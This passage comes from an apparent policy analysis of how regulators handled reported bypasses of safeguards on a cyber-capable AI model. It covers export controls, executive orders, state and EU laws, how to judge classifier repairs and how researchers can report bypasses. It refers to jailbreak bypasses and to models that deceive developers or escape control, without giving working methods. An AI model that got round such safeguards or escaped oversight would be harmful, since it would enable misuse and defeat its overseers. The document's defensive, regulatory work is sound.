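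The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that computers run, even though someone can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests a legal theory under which the bypass itself would matter. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers could meet that definition. To justify banning all foreign access on this basis, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers. A court might then have to consider how serious Amazon's finding was.

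Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on June 15, before the letter was public. The later analysis, written when the provisions the department had cited were available, described it as "novel and uncertain". This view seems better supported. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Legislators would have had less reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered remote use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

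### The June 2 executive order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary process for the most capable models. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

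The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two new models. The department used its separate powers over exports, so this did not strictly contradict the order. But a developer that relied on the order to learn what the government could do would have been badly misled.

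The order also never mentions safeguards, and its threshold depends on what a model can do. Officials could follow it exactly, learn that Fable 5 was very good at hacking and never test whether the public could use that ability by bypassing the safeguards. Thirty days would be long enough for such a test, since UK AISI had a bypass for single exchanges within hours.

Much of the order concerns hardening computer systems against attack. It directed agencies to speed up the defense of government systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. These measures could reduce the harm from a future bypass, whichever model it affects. However, the order's deadlines are for agencies to start the work, and a small utility may take years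 to finish it.

An official told Axios that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the government decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

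Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a near-final model is useful for judging safeguards, because results from an early version may not apply to the product the public gets.

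The framework does not cover open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

The government has also influenced releases just by asking. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes that in June the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Requests are quick and flexible, but a developer can't easily appeal one, and the public may never learn what evidence prompted it.

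### European and state laws

The EU AI Act gives regulators more formal powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to add protections or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026, as the business-training company Enterprise DNA notes. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, but lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

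California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline. Under SB 53, a critical incident generally involves actual injury, or a model that deceives its developer or escapes its control. Amazon's researchers caused no injury, so their finding probably would not have required a report.

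Neither these laws nor the executive order defines how much circumvention is too much. They set no maximum break rate, no minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand attack and no rule that distinguishes a narrow bypass from a universal one. European regulators could still find a developer's safeguards inadequate, but they would have to argue it case by case. In California, a developer that promised little in its framework would be unlikely to violate it. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the American rules more broadly, writing that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

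Legislators would struggle to set a numerical threshold. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. A fixed threshold could also become outdated within months as attackers improve. A law might do better to specify who tests the safeguards, how much access the testers get and what happens after a serious result, and to let a technical agency update the threshold.

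### Powers that Congress might create

Several proposals would give the US government clearer authority. They differ in what officials could block and at what stage.

| Proposal | Power or duty | Bearing on a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy framework, June 2026 | Government could block or deter release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Could cover a model whose safeguards are too weak |
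| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Could stop misuse in progress |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers would owe a duty of care, and Washington could block unsafe models | Depends on how the final text defines "unsafe" |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Government could block risky training | Acts before anyone has safeguards to bypass |

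The first of these appears in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which also warns against overly broad regulatory power. Days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Amodei also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as quoted by Rozenshtein. OpenAI also published a blueprint in June, but its proposed independent evaluator could not block a release, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

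The kill switch bill, described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would mainly ensure that a shutdown is technically possible. Anthropic had already shown that it was, at least for a model running on servers the developer controls. The requirement to be able to slow a system down may be more useful, because limiting requests per account would slow automated attacks and leave more time to detect them, without cutting off ordinary users. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on the proposed emergency power for Homeland Security.

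The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If a weak federal law replaced the state reporting rules, regulators might hear about fewer serious incidents than they do now.

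*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced development. It would let the government block risky training. Officials would have to judge a model by abilities it doesn't yet have, so this power would be closer to an unprotected-capability standard than to a graded one. The testing and auditing requirements would be more relevant to bypasses, since auditors could check the safeguards before release.

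None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which could help a bill advance, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may be unreceptive.

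### Judging the repair to Fable 5

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the specific technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic doesn't publish the number of tests behind this figure. By the rule of three, about 300 attempts without a failure would support it. An automated technique is easy to run that many times, so Anthropic may well have run many more tests.

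The scope of the 99% figure is less clear. Anthropic writes that the classifier targets the behavior described in the report but gives the 99% figure for the technique, and the two could differ a great deal. If the puzzle publisher trains a filter to catch requests to proofread a crossword grid, the filter may stop 99% of them and still miss requests to mark a grid as a schoolteacher would.

A classifier can block nearly every use of one method and still be easy to bypass. Suppose that it stops 99% of attempts with the reported wording, and that there are ten other wordings, each of which it stops 80% of the time. If the results are independent, an attacker who tries each of the ten once has a chance of

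1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 89%

of getting through at least once. The developer's 99% figure would still be accurate.

To find such weaknesses, an outside team should write new versions of the attack and keep them from the developer until the repair is finished. Otherwise the developer may train the classifier on the examples later used to test it. The next table shows invented results for a repair that looks excellent by one measure and much weaker by others.

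| Requests tested | Blocked before the repair | Blocked after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reported method | 5% | 99.5% |
| New wordings written by the developer | 10% | 96% |
| New wordings written by outsiders | 10% | 70% |
| Unrelated methods of getting the same help | 40% | 42% |
| Harmless programming requests | 2% | 6% |

The developer could truthfully announce the 99.5%, but a regulator should pay more attention to the 70%, which suggests that the classifier has learned only part of the pattern, and to the 42%, which shows that other routes still work almost as well as before. The last row shows that the repair also blocks more harmless programming requests. If users make a million of these a day, it blocks an additional 40,000.

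Anthropic doesn't report the rate at which its real classifier blocks additional harmless requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix was precise or mostly just blocked more. Blocking harmless requests affects security as well as convenience. Users who keep getting pointless refusals may learn to reword their requests until one works, which makes them harder to distinguish from attackers during monitoring.

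CAISI's tests are the best sign that the fix made a real difference, because CAISI is outside Anthropic. But according to Anthropic, CAISI praised both the old and new safeguards, so its praise can't explain why the government restricted Fable 5 with the old ones and released it with the new ones. Comparing how both sets of safeguards handled new variants of Amazon's method would have been more informative.

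### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic also made four commitments when the controls ended. It will give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and provide technical staff to help them run tests. It will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It will dedicate teams and computing power to joint research. Finally, it will work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

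The first commitment covers the safeguards as well as the model, which fixes a weakness in the executive order. A team that can attack the finished product before release may find a problem like Amazon's when there are no customers to cut off. With the second commitment, officials would no longer depend on chance to hear about a bypass.

These promises aren't legally binding, and most are too vague to enforce. Anthropic doesn't define a significant bypass or say how many days "quickly" means. A regulator could make the promises more useful by agreeing on how severe a bypass must be to require a report and when that report is due. Anthropic wrote that strong regulation should turn such rules into law and apply them equally to all leading developers, which would prevent a company from gaining an advantage by promising less.

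### When to lift a restriction

A regulator can decide when to lift a suspension by making the same comparison that justified it. Suppose officials suspended a model because they saw a 5% chance that attackers would soon completely bypass its safeguards, and they considered a suspension worthwhile above 1%. A repair that fixes the underlying weakness may cut the chance to 0.5%, which would justify lifting the suspension, but one that blocks only the reported wording may leave it at 4%. Officials will never know these probabilities so precisely, but testing the repair against unfamiliar variants of the attack can still determine whether they should lift the suspension.

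Officials should set the conditions for lifting a restriction when they impose it. Rozenshtein describes the June letter as "standardless". A better order would name the behavior the developer must block, the tests it must pass and the agency that will run them. It would also expire after a few weeks unless officials gave reasons for renewing it. An expiry date protects the developer if the agencies can't agree. Such disagreement seems to have delayed Fable 5 in late June.

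A model can also return in stages. The government let approved organizations use Mythos 5 before it let the public use Fable 5. That order made sense for defenders, who needed the stronger model most. The government might have been able to restore Fable 5 for the public at the same time, with all programming work sent to Opus 4.8 until the classifier was ready.

### How researchers can report a bypass

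Regulators can act early only if someone tells them or the developer about a bypass. Anthropic's program on HackerOne accepts reports from anyone of ways to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards, without a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they may report the same method to other developers whose models are affected.

That freedom is unusual, as Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave explain in AI Frontiers. The confidentiality terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programs for weapons-related outputs leave it unclear whether a researcher who finds a bypass that works on both companies' models may report it to both. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude bypasses from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's product and found no way to describe a method and no confirmation that anyone had received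 their report.

They ask developers to make four changes now. Confidentiality agreements should protect the dangerous details but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair, and should always allow reports to governments and affected competitors. Developers should publish their criteria for severity and ideally offer an independent appeal. Developers should also accept reports all year and across all dangerous subjects, and regularly share bypasses and repairs with one another, as some already do through the Frontier Model Forum.

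In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, have specialists grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, researchers could publish and collect a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

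The template for this is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, academics from several American universities released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, though developers don't have to take part. The clearinghouse in the June executive order, by contrast, is for flaws in ordinary software. AI models may find many of those flaws, but a report about a bypass of the model itself might not belong there.

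A central clearinghouse would also collect the methods attackers most want, so it would need very good security. It should probably store the most dangerous methods separately and give only a few people access to them. Even so, the present arrangement is worse in one important respect, because if a developer ignores a researcher, the researcher may publish the method to force a repair, which makes it available to every attacker.

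### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Regulators learn about individual failures from reports. FAR.AI has also tried to define what every leading model should withstand. It published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026 alongside the cost comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Version 1.0 consists of popular bypass techniques and systematic ways to combine them. FAR.AI included only attacks that other developers' products already withstand, so no company can object that a defense doesn't exist.

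Failing the standard is strong evidence of neglect, because a competitor has already solved the problem. Passing it proves much less, and FAR.AI stresses that a pass "does not certify a model as secure", since a skilled attacker may invent a new attack. If a model fails, a regulator could therefore require its developer to repair it by a fixed date, but the regulator should not let a developer dismiss a new report because its model passed.

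FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the products they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need further testing. The standard would also help answer the complaint that officials singled out Anthropic, because the same test would apply to everyone.

The standard would lag behind new attacks, because when an attack works against every developer's safeguards, no developer has a defense in use that the standard could require. It also measures only the safeguards, so it would treat a harmless model and a Mythos-class model alike. Regulators would still need to assess what an attacker gains from a bypass.

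### A checklist for a new report

A regulator who receives a report of a bypass could work through these steps. Several can run at the same time.

1. If someone is already using the method to cause serious harm, ask the developer to block it at once, by suspending the model if necessary, and investigate afterwards.
2. Write down the product version, the type of account, the number of attempts and the human help involved. Let as few people as possible see the method.
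3. Ask the developer to search its logs for the method and report the result within a day.
4. Have an independent laboratory reproduce the bypass on the public product with every safeguard running.
5. Compare the output with what other available tools produce, and include problems that weaker models fail.
6. Try the method on randomly chosen tasks of the same kind, and give a skilled team a few days to broaden it.
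7. Test other developers' models and notify every company affected.
8. Choose the mildest response that would prevent the harm in time, and confirm that the law allows it.
9. Give the developer the evidence, a deadline and the conditions for lifting any restriction, in writing.
10. Test the repair with attacks the developer has not seen, and measure how many harmless requests it blocks.
11. Publish the severity scores and the reasons for the decision once the method no longer works.
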